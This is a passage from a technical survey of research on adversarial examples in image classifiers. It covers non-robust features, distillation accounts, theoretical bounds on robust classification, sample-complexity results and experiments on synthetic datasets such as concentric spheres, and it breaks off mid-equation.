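Goh measured the leak on CIFAR-10. He took the ten features of a linear classifier whose robustness he could verify mathematically, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. With random labels, the new classifier classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly. With shifted labels, it classified 6.81% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

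Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the 88% matches what Ilyas and colleagues reported for ImageNet animals. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3% with random labels. Measured against 63.3%, the leak accounts for at least about a quarter of the improvement over guessing, and nonlinear robust features could leak more. Goh considers it plausible that non-robust features drive most of the shifted-label result. The evidence for learnable fragile patterns therefore rests mainly on the shifted-label experiment, and the random-label figure overstates it.

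### Learning as copying

In another comment in the 2019 exchange, Eric Wallace proposed that the second network is copying the first. Every perturbed image has the label that the first network assigns to it, so the training set records the first network's predictions. Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. Wallace showed that distillation can work without adversarial perturbations. New networks learned from ordinary images that another model had mislabeled, and even learned to classify handwritten digits from pictures of clothing.

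Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is close to their own explanation. They argue that the second network must be copying features rather than weights, since it can have a different architecture, and that copied features help on new photographs only if they predict the label there. They suggest that Wallace's mislabeled images work in the same way. A moderately accurate model may call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new network trained on that mistake learns the same association, which is roughly true of real frog pictures.

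They also point to Nakkiran's dataset, whose labels agree with the first network's outputs almost as consistently as the labels made with PGD do. The new network still did not recover the first network's rule, so consistent labels alone are not enough to recover it.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a geometric account that does not rely on non-robust features. Suppose a network separates cats from guacamole with a decision boundary that passes a small distance ε below every cat image and ε above every guacamole image. An attack moves each cat image down by 2ε, so that it lies ε below the boundary, and moves each guacamole image up by the same amount. With the attacker's labels, the old boundary still separates the two groups of altered images. A second network that learns roughly this boundary from the altered images will also classify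 the unaltered ones correctly. Nakkiran's images are a problem for this account too, because they also lie across the first network's boundary, but the second network learned a different boundary from them.

In both the feature account and the copying account, the second network acquires something the first network used. The accounts differ on whether this had to be a property of the data distribution.

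### What the proofs imply

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that learning from perturbations works for a simple kind of network. It has one trained hidden layer, two output classes labeled +1 and −1, and training inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps, run for long enough, then gives a network whose decision on an input *z* has the same sign as

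*g*(*z*) = Σ λ<sub>n</sub> *y*<sub>n</sub> ⟨*x*<sub>n</sub>, *z*⟩,

where *x*<sub>n</sub> and *y*<sub>n</sub> are the training inputs and labels, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which measures how well two inputs line up. The weights λ<sub>n</sub> are all positive and lie within fixed limits, so every training example has some influence.

The l2 perturbation that changes *g* fastest points along Σ λ<sub>n</sub> *y*<sub>n</sub> *x*<sub>n</sub> or in the opposite direction. The sum combines all the training examples, each added or subtracted according to its label, although the resulting perturbation may look like noise.

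Now train a second network on the perturbed inputs, with new labels *t*<sub>n</sub>. Its decision has the same sign as

Σ μ<sub>n</sub> *t*<sub>n</sub> ⟨*x*<sub>n</sub>, *z*⟩ / Σ μ<sub>n</sub> + ε · *g*(*z*) / ‖Σ λ<sub>n</sub> *y*<sub>n</sub> *x*<sub>n</sub>‖,

where the μ<sub>n</sub> are the second network's own positive weights. The first term comes from the original inputs with their misleading labels, and the second is the first network's rule, scaled by the size of the perturbation. If the new labels are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. For a test input that resembles all *N* training examples slightly, in *d* dimensions, the first term is at most of order *d*/*N* and the second is of order *d*/√*N*. With enough examples the second term wins, and the two networks agree. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training examples and have little in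 common with the rest.

This proof does not require the original labels to be predictable. Kumano and colleagues tested it on a dataset of random noise with random labels, which has no predictive features. They trained one network on the dataset, used it to make perturbations, added these to fresh noise, and trained a second network on the result. With 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 perturbed inputs, the second network classified 99% of the original dataset correctly, though it was not trained on any of it. Without the perturbations, its accuracy was 50%.

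Perturbations can therefore convey whatever the first network fitted, including labels it memorized. A network's ability to learn from perturbations is not, by itself, evidence of predictive patterns in the data distribution. Ilyas and colleagues have stronger evidence, because their second network succeeded on test photographs that neither network had trained on.

The proofs also depend on the learning algorithm. The formula for *g* describes the implicit bias of gradient training, which arrives at this rule among the many that fit the same examples. A method that arrived at another rule would produce different perturbations from the same data.

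The theorem holds only for small perturbations, of order √(*d*/*N*), whereas budgets in practice are of order √*d*. For CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images, that makes practical budgets roughly 220 times larger. The noise experiment was less successful on real images. With l2 perturbations on pure noise, networks reached 27.9% accuracy on MNIST and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), but only 10.2% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. In a second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano and colleagues removed the condition on angles and proved similar results for wide two-layer networks on any data distribution.

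### Learning without labels

If fragile patterns are present in the images, one might expect other ways of learning from those images to use them too. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) by comparing ordinary supervised training with three self-supervised methods, which learn to represent images without class labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of one picture. Masked image modeling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise.

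They rebuilt the robust and non-robust sets of Ilyas and colleagues and trained networks on each set with all four methods. For the self-supervised methods, they fitted a linear classifier to the learned representations, using labels from the same set. The table gives each network's accuracy on ordinary test images, divided by the same method's accuracy after training on the original images.

| Training set | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
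|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and are "not really useful". Their results support the claim about shortcuts better than the claim about usefulness. With ten classes, a ratio of 0.307 is still better than guessing if the method classifies more than a third of the test images correctly when trained on the originals. The low scores also have a simpler explanation. A network that learns to fill in missing patches has to represent what is visible and can ignore a faint perturbation, but in the non-robust set the visible content is unrelated to the label. The low score then shows that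 the method did not pick up the fragile patterns, which may still be present and predictive.

That result is still important for the question of causes, because the images were the same and changing the training objective changed how much the network relied on fragile patterns. The effect also appeared in the other direction. When Li and colleagues made a non-robust set by attacking a contrastive network, a new contrastive network trained on it reached 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised one reached only 18.71%.

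Adversarial examples also transferred well between three supervised architectures, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network of the same architecture. Part of this gap comes from the details of the attack. Examples made with the full contrastive objective reduced accuracy on the classification task from 78.51% to 70.31%. When Li and colleagues simplified the objective to only push an image's representation away from its original value, accuracy fell to 33.20%. Attacking the classification loss directly reduced accuracy to 0.78%.

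### Sorting bugs from features

If both kinds of adversarial example exist, it matters how common each is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* by checking how other networks respond to each example. For every network they attacked, they trained four more with the same architecture and training procedure but different random seeds, and averaged the four outputs. Their score for an adversarial example is

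JS<sub>Δ</sub> = JS( *F*(*x*<sub>src</sub>), *F*(*x*<sub>adv</sub>) ) / ρ,

where *F* is the averaged output, *x*<sub>src</sub> the original image and *x*<sub>adv</sub> the altered one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changed the four networks' output as much as replacing the picture with one from the other class would. A score near 0 means that they hardly responded, which marks the example as a bug of the attacked network.

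The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that score below each of three thresholds. Crawford and colleagues made the examples with 100 steps of targeted PGD under an l-infinity budget. They treat the two kinds as ends of a continuous range, so no threshold sharply separates them.

| Network | Budget | Robust accuracy | Score below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
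| Standard training | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Standard training | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard training | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Standard training | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
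| Adversarial training | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Standard training on the robust set | 3/255 | 42.2% | 8.3% | 27.8% | 40.3% |
| Standard training on the robust set | 5/255 | 9.3% | 7.7% | 22.6% | 30.9% |
| Standard training on the robust set | 8/255 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 6.4% | 9.6% |

Nearly two thirds of the successful examples against the standard network scored below 0.10 at a budget of 1/255, but almost none did at 8/255. Against an adversarially trained network, this drop came at much larger budgets. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features do, and that gradient attacks favor features once the budget is large enough. They also found that changing the optimizer made bugs rarer without making the learned features more robust.

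The share near zero at 8/255 reflects the examples PGD tends to find, not all those that exist. Nakkiran's attack produced non-transferring examples at the same budget for nearly every image. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the label has flipped, and it can alter shared features along the way. An example may therefore get a high score even if a bug alone could have fooled the network.

Crawford and colleagues checked the score in two ways, first by repeating Nakkiran's relearning experiment. Networks trained on non-transferring examples reached 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples.

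The second check was to apply the random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes used in training to the adversarial examples. A network responding to a real feature should ignore such changes. Ordinary adversarial examples, made at a budget of 16/255, kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Non-transferring examples kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the attacked network went back to the true label 85.7% of the time. Bugs thus depend on the exact position and color of the pixels much more than features do.

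### Shared by the networks or present in the data

The score relies on the assumption that a perturbation has altered a feature of the data if several separately trained networks respond to it. Crawford and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that networks trained from different random seeds tend to reach similar decision boundaries. They expect it to fail for some architectures and datasets, particularly where results vary a lot between training runs.

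But the attacked network and the four others share their architecture, loss, optimizer and training schedule as well as their data, and differ only in the seed. If that combination leads every network to the same fragile pattern, the pattern will be scored as coming from the data even though the algorithm helped produce it. Given the results of Li and colleagues, a group of contrastive networks would probably respond much less to the same perturbations, and many examples that now count as features might then count as bugs.

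The relearning experiments partly support the claim that vulnerability comes from the data. A new network trained on perturbations with high scores can classify photographs it has never seen, so the shared patterns do predict the label and in that sense belong to the data. But some accurate learners might not rely on them, and the algorithm can be ruled out as a cause only if nearly all accurate learners would. A better test would use networks with different architectures and training objectives, and count a pattern as a feature of the data only if all of them responded to it.

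### Re-testing the robust dataset

The best evidence that changing the training data can be enough to produce some robustness is the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues. Standard training on it gave 21.85% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5. They measured this with PGD, and later researchers asked whether the robustness would hold under stronger attacks.

The first version of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reported that a network trained on a rebuilt robust set had 15.71% robust accuracy under PGD but only 3.65% under AutoAttack. But in a revised version, Li and colleagues report 18.93% under AutoAttack at the same budget, which is close to the original result.

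The revision also shows that the robustness gained from training on the robust set depends heavily on data augmentation, the random alterations that training routines apply to images. Adding random flips and crops raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 19.49% under the l2 attack, and from 4.27% to 12.37% under an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Accuracy on unaltered images rose much less, from 77.82% to 81.79%. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe had earlier reported that the robust set gives no robustness under AutoAttack, but Li and colleagues point out that those experiments did not use augmentation.

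Crawford and colleagues found that the robustness from standard training on the robust set fell sharply at larger perturbations. At 3/255, this training gave 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 3.7% for standard training on the original images and 83.2% for adversarial training. At 8/255, it gave 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it gave 12.7% at 8/255, compared with 63.2% for adversarial training.

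Changing only the data therefore made networks partially robust to small perturbations, but gave them almost no robustness at 8/255, the budget at which researchers usually compare defenses. The narrow claim of Engstrom and colleagues still holds, since ordinary training methods do not produce equally fragile networks on every dataset. The broader claim that removing fragile features from the data would make standard training robust has little support at that budget.

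Li and colleagues take the shortfall as a sign of a second weakness, in the model, which robust features cannot repair and which calls for something like adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues disagree and argue that the network had learned fragile features again. They point out that bugs make up only a small part of the successful attacks on these networks, with fewer than 10% of those attacks scoring below 0.10 at 8/255.

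To check, they used the network trained on the robust set to build another "robust" set by the same procedure. The new images mostly looked like the random pictures they started from, as they do when the procedure uses a standard network. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly made up of fragile ones, so a set built to contain only robust features still contains fragile ones that a learner can use if it tends to rely on them. In their view, a dataset's features depend on how a network processes the images, not on the dataset alone.

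Other ways of altering the images might work better, so the failure of this dataset does not rule out that another one could make standard training robust.

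## Whether natural images allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust

Standard training can be at fault for missing an accurate, robust classifier only if one exists for real photographs. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* counts human vision as an imperfect example of such a classifier. Other researchers have looked for evidence in the images themselves.

### The distance between classes

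If a cat picture and a dog picture lay within twice the attacker's budget of each other, the attacker could turn both into the same image halfway between them, and no classifier could label that image correctly for both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether four standard datasets contain such pairs. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using l-infinity distance. They repeated the search after giving every image a random label.

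| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training to training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the true labels, every distance is more than twice the budget. The figures exclude a handful of faulty images, such as an SVHN picture that appears twice with different labels.

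Yang and colleagues prove that such a gap makes a robust classifier possible. Suppose the classes are at least 2*r* apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the class with the closest member. If an attacker moves a cat picture by less than *r*, the picture is still less than *r* from the cats and more than *r* from every other class, so its label stays the same. For the CIFAR-10 training images, *r* is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual limit on an attacker's changes.

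This rule requires the distance to every possible member of a class, but a learner has only the training images. A new cat picture is not at distance 0 from the training cats, and it may be closer to a training dog than to any of them. The usual nearest-neighbor classifier would then misclassify it even without an attack. Yang and colleagues point out that this classifier matches the rule only with unlimited data.

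With random labels on CIFAR-10, the closest pair of images with different labels was still 0.125 apart, about twice the distance needed for robustness. A rule that is robust on the training images therefore exists even when the labels have nothing to do with the pictures, but it would be useless on new images. The measured distances remove one obstacle to a robust classifier, but they are not evidence that anyone could learn one.

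Yang and colleagues also trained networks with the test images included in the training data. On CIFAR-10, such a network reached 100.00% ordinary accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy, so a common architecture can represent a classifier robust on these images. Without the test images, the same method reached 83.87% ordinary accuracy and 41.75% robust accuracy. Adversarial training showed a similar gap between training and test images, with robust accuracy of about 93% and 43.51% respectively under ten steps of PGD.

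"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" attributes the conflict between accuracy and robustness to current training methods, which generalize poorly, leaving a gap between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the robust accuracy of the paper's best CIFAR-10 method from 48.58% to 52.32%. But a shortage of training images could also cause this gap, whatever the method.

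### Classes confined to a small region

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* deals with whole distributions instead of samples. It proves that a classifier with robust error of at most δ can exist only if at least one class has a share of 1 − δ or more of its images in a region with volume at most

*C* · exp(−*n*ε),

where *n* is the number of input values, ε is the l2 budget and *C* is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class.

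An image is safe only if it lies inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class and more than ε from the boundary. In high dimensions, very little of a region's volume is that far from the boundary. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image) by 1% leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

Two classes could share the same small region, so the paper also requires the classes to be separated. At least a share 1 − δ of each class's images must lie in that class's region, and at most a share γ may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. A classifier with robust error of at most δ + γ then exists. Unlike the rule of Yang and colleagues, this result allows a small share of images to lie close to another class. It doesn't provide a general method for learning the classifier.

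### When standard training would be enough

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) count a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a person, gives the image the same label before and after it. They prove that if the reference is Bayes-optimal and there is only one Bayes-optimal rule, minimizing the ordinary error, as standard training aims to do, also gives a robust classifier.

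This result depends partly on the new definition. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, with one reliable coordinate and thousands of weak ones, the perturbation changes the Bayes-optimal label, so it doesn't count as an attack under the new definition. Under the usual definition, Suggala and colleagues also have to assume that some Bayes-optimal rule almost never changes its label within ε of an image. Where no such rule exists, giving enough weight to robustness during training reduces accuracy.

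The theorem also assumes that training searches all possible classifiers and finds the exact minimum of the error on the true distribution. With a finite training set, a learner can at best come close to that minimum, and a classifier that comes close can still be easy to fool. Suggala and colleagues give an example with two Gaussian classes that differ in only *k* of *d* coordinates. A linear classifier has the right weights on those *k* coordinates and tiny weights on the others. Its accuracy is within two percentage points of the best possible, but an attacker can fool it on at least 95% of examples by changing each coordinate by an amount of order 1/√(*d* − *k*).

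The assumption of a single Bayes-optimal rule fails when the classes are fully separated or when the images fill only a low-dimensional part of the input space. Any two rules that agree on all the images are then equally accurate, whatever they do elsewhere. A gap between classes allows a robust classifier to exist, but standard training may not find it, because a fragile classifier can have the same ordinary error. In another example from Suggala and colleagues, the data do not vary in *d* − *k* directions. Gradient descent does not change the weights in those directions, so they keep their random starting values. The resulting classifier is Bayes-optimal, but an attacker can fool it on at least 95% of examples.

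### Bounds that apply to every classifier

The main theoretical evidence against a robust classifier comes from theorems that limit every classifier, however it was trained. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that natural images come from a smooth generator. The generator turns a list of *d* independent Gaussian random numbers into an image, and a small change to the list makes only a small change to the image. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor *L*, and no class has more than half of the images, then for every classifier a share of at least

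1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2*L*²)

of images have a perturbation of length η or less that changes the classifier's decision. At η = 2*L*, this share is 83%.

The proof uses the fact that if a region contains half of the probability of a Gaussian distribution, nearly all of the rest lies within a short distance of it. How short this distance is relative to the image's length depends on *d*. If *L* is 1 and a typical image is as long as a typical list of random numbers, about √*d*, a perturbation of length 2 is 20% of the image's length for *d* = 100 and 2% for *d* = 10,000.

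Using a generator with *d* = 100 trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues estimated that a perturbation no longer than 10% of a typical image's length can change any classifier's prediction on at least a quarter of the images. This limit is too loose to rule out robustness at the usual budgets. An image with all its values at one half has an l2 length of about 28, and 10% of that is more than five times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Real networks were also far less robust than the limit allows. A perturbation of 0.02% of the typical length changed a standard network's predictions on a quarter of the images, and 0.2% did the same for an adversarially trained network.

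The assumption of a smooth generator also conflicts with the gap between classes that Yang and colleagues measured. A smooth generator that makes images of both cats and dogs must also make every stage of a gradual change from one to the other. If such in-between images do not occur in nature, the bound becomes weaker or disappears. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision resists small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very large *d*. Schmidt and colleagues object that a limit on all classifiers, including people, cannot explain why networks fail on images that people still recognize.

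*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* replaces the generator with an assumption about how thinly each class is spread. Images with *n* values between 0 and 1 lie in an *n*-dimensional cube. Let *U* be the highest probability density of a class, where 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. If a classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to that class, then a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within l2 distance ε, with probability at least

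1 − *U* · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

This is the corrected form of the bound in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). For *U* = 1 and ε = 0.5, the probability is at least 85%. However, *U* = 1 means that images are spread evenly over the cube, and such images would look like static. Photographs are concentrated in tiny parts of the cube, which makes *U* enormous and the bound negative, and therefore uninformative. For an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the bound is negative even when *U* is 1.

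Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this crowding in three image collections. For each class, they computed the volume of a box containing all its images, with sides along the main directions in which the images vary. At 32 by 32 pixels, the average for classes of food photographs corresponds to about 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁴ of the cube. The figure is rough, because they had to add tens of thousands of flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies to each class to get a volume above zero. But the bound is so far from applying that a better estimate would hardly matter. They did not test whether the classes are also far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, a test they consider generally intractable for real images.

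### Whether larger images are harder to defend

These theorems have encouraged the idea that networks are vulnerable because images have so many dimensions. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* tests this idea by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a *b* by *b* block of identical pixels. The paper proves that the smallest l2 perturbation that can defeat every classifier becomes exactly *b* times longer. The image's l2 length also grows by a factor of *b*, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image.

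Standard networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the paper attributes to a weakness of the training process. Adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling. The paper also compares enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 images, which have nearly the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The paper attributes this to CIFAR-10 classes being more varied and less crowded together, which it says lowers the limit for every classifier, but it did not measure that limit directly.

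Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large photographs to several sizes. At each size they trained 16 networks, using each of four architectures once with standard training and once with each of three defenses. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at each size, and the corresponding l2 length.

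| Images | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | l2 length, 64 × 64 | l2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images, sorted by generator | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacking larger images took a change that was 6 to 23 times smaller per pixel value but had a greater total l2 length, so whether they are easier to attack depends on which measure is used.

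Even the drop in the per-value figure need not come from the images. A classifier for 256-pixel images could average each four-by-four block of pixels and give the averages to a network trained on 64-pixel images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier would withstand at least as much change per value as the smaller network does. But it would also have the smaller network's ordinary accuracy, which was typically lower. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the distribution of real images or the networks.

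### Too few examples

A robust classifier may exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues shows how this can happen.

Suppose examples have *d* = 10,000 coordinates. Each coordinate has a mean of +1 or −1 for one class and the opposite for the other, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner with a single example can multiply it by its label, +1 or −1, and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, the class means contribute about 10,000 to the score in the right direction, and the noise typically shifts the score by about 2,600 either way, so the classifier is almost always right.

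An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.25 does the most damage by moving every coordinate against the sign of its weight. Because the weights come from one noisy example, their average size is about 4.1, so the attack moves the score by 10,000 × 0.25 × 4.1, or about 10,200. This cancels the contribution of the class means, so the classifier is wrong about half the time.

If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise in the weights cancels out. The average size of the weights falls to about 1.5, and the attack moves the score by only about 3,800. The score is then still about 6,200 on the correct side, more than six times the typical effect of the noise, so the classifier is almost always right under attack as well.

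The same effect explains their general result that robustness requires about √*d* times as many examples as accuracy. The number needed also grows with the square of the budget.

No algorithm can avoid this, because the training examples give only an estimate of the class means. When there are few examples, the estimate is small enough in every coordinate for an attacker to subtract it, and the examples then give the learner no way to tell the two classes apart. One perturbation per class works against every learner trained on those examples, so in this model adversarial examples transfer even between learners that share only their training data.

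Schmidt and colleagues saw similar effects on real images. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained model classified attacked training images almost perfectly, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy leveled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did. The learner also affected how much data was necessary. On MNIST, a fixed first layer that pushed pixels toward black or white greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where most pixels are neither black nor white.

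Robust learning can require more examples than ordinary learning even when there is a gap between the classes. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies distributions for which a perfectly robust linear classifier exists. In the family it considers, the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the dimension, but the paper proves a lower bound for robust learning that grows with the dimension.

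### Changing the distribution and keeping the meaning

The distribution of pixel values can also affect robustness when the number of images and their labels stay the same. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes experiments that made MNIST and CIFAR-10 more like each other. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so the researchers smoothed the digits to create shades of gray. CIFAR-10 pixels take many intermediate values, so the researchers pushed these values toward the extremes. People could still recognize the altered pictures, but robust accuracy changed.

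This data swap shows that two datasets with the same meaning to a person can produce networks that differ in robustness. It doesn't show whether the swap changed the best possible robust accuracy or only how close the training method came to it.

### The robustness reached so far

When Schmidt and colleagues wrote in 2018, the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual l-infinity budget was 47%. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attacks used for the earlier figure. The distribution of the test images did not change between the two results, so it cannot have limited robust accuracy to 47%.

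The remaining errors are harder to explain. The gap between classes suggests that robust accuracy could go much higher than 75.28%. But researchers know the Bayes-optimal classifier only for some synthetic images, not for CIFAR-10, so they don't know the highest robust accuracy possible there.

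## Training on synthetic images for which a robust classifier is known

Researchers who generate training data from a known distribution can derive the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is otherwise unavailable. They can then attack it and compare it with a network trained on the same data.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Each example is a random point on one of the spheres, labeled by which sphere it is on. A rule that compares a point's distance from the center with 1.15 classifies every point correctly.

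A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, classified 20 million new points without an error. Gilmer and colleagues still found errors by running PGD along the sphere, rescaling the point after every step to preserve its length and therefore its true label. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the data point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Staying on the sphere matters because even the best boundary is only 0.15 from every data point, so an attacker who could change a point's length would reach it easily. A perfect classifier makes no errors anywhere on the spheres themselves.

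They also proved that any classifier with errors on the inner sphere must have them close to most points. If it misclassifies a share μ of a sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √*n*,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, a classifier with 1% error has an average distance of at most about 0.10. To double that distance, its error rate would have to fall to about two in a million. Errors are farthest from other points when they form a single round cap. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, and even a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost that far.

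The 60 networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained, using three designs and various amounts of data, came close to this limit. For their error rates, they were about as robust as the geometry allows. What remains to explain is why they made any errors, and here the learner matters. One of the three designs has hidden units that square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the axes, it assigns a point *z* to the inner sphere if

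Σ α<sub>i</sub> *z*<sub>i</sub>² < 1,

where the α<sub>i</sub> are coefficients that depend on its weights. It makes no errors if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 (1 divided by 1.3²) and 1.

Training on 50 million points gave this network a perfect solution. When it was trained on a fixed set of one million, most of its coefficients were outside the range a perfect solution requires, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the errors in the coefficients average out. But an attacker can cause a misclassification by moving the point toward the coordinates whose coefficients are too large.

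Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and trained it further. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Cross-entropy loss falls as a network becomes more confident on typical points, even if the network also develops errors in places that random sampling almost never reaches.

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) describes the spheres in this experiment as under-sampled. The nearest-neighbor rule, for example, fails on the outer sphere because points there are generally closer to inner points than to one another, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) explains. Two random outer points are typically about 1.84 apart, while an outer and an inner point are about 1.64 apart. But a spectral method, which builds a feature from the distances between examples, gives a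 nearly perfect classifier even under attack. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that a model whose output stays the same under rotation would need only one training point from each sphere. The number of examples needed therefore depends heavily on what the learner assumes.

The link between test error and distance to an error is looser for real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST digits and lies an average l2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network made errors on 0.7% of digits, but its average distance to an error was only 1.3, so its test error alone can't explain its fragility.

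### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's dataset of black and white squares isolates a different cause, overfitting to wrong labels. Each square is the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and its pixels are either all close to +1 (white) or all close to −1 (black), with random noise of up to 0.1. The label gives the color, but 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can identify the color correctly even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9.

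Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures. The network was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its decision on almost every test image.

The vulnerability requires both wrong labels and pixel noise. If every label were correct, the network would have nothing misleading to memorize. Pixel noise is needed because all white squares would otherwise be identical, and no network could give some of them a different label. To fit a mislabeled square that differs from its neighbors only by faint noise, the network's output has to change steeply over a short distance.

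Two squares of the same color never differ by more than 0.2 at any pixel, so by Sanyal and colleagues' argument, any network that fits the wrong labels is vulnerable to perturbations of 0.2. But the ResNet18 failed at a twentieth of that size, so it was far more fragile than fitting the wrong labels alone would make it. Correct labels would have prevented the problem, as would stopping training after the first pass, which counts as a change to the learning algorithm.

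### Faces and digits from a known distribution

Spheres and squares don't look much like photographs, but Richardson and Weiss generated realistic faces and digits from a model simple enough for them to calculate the Bayes-optimal classifier.

The model is a mixture of factor analyzers. A single factor analyzer produces an image as

*x* = μ + *Az* + η,

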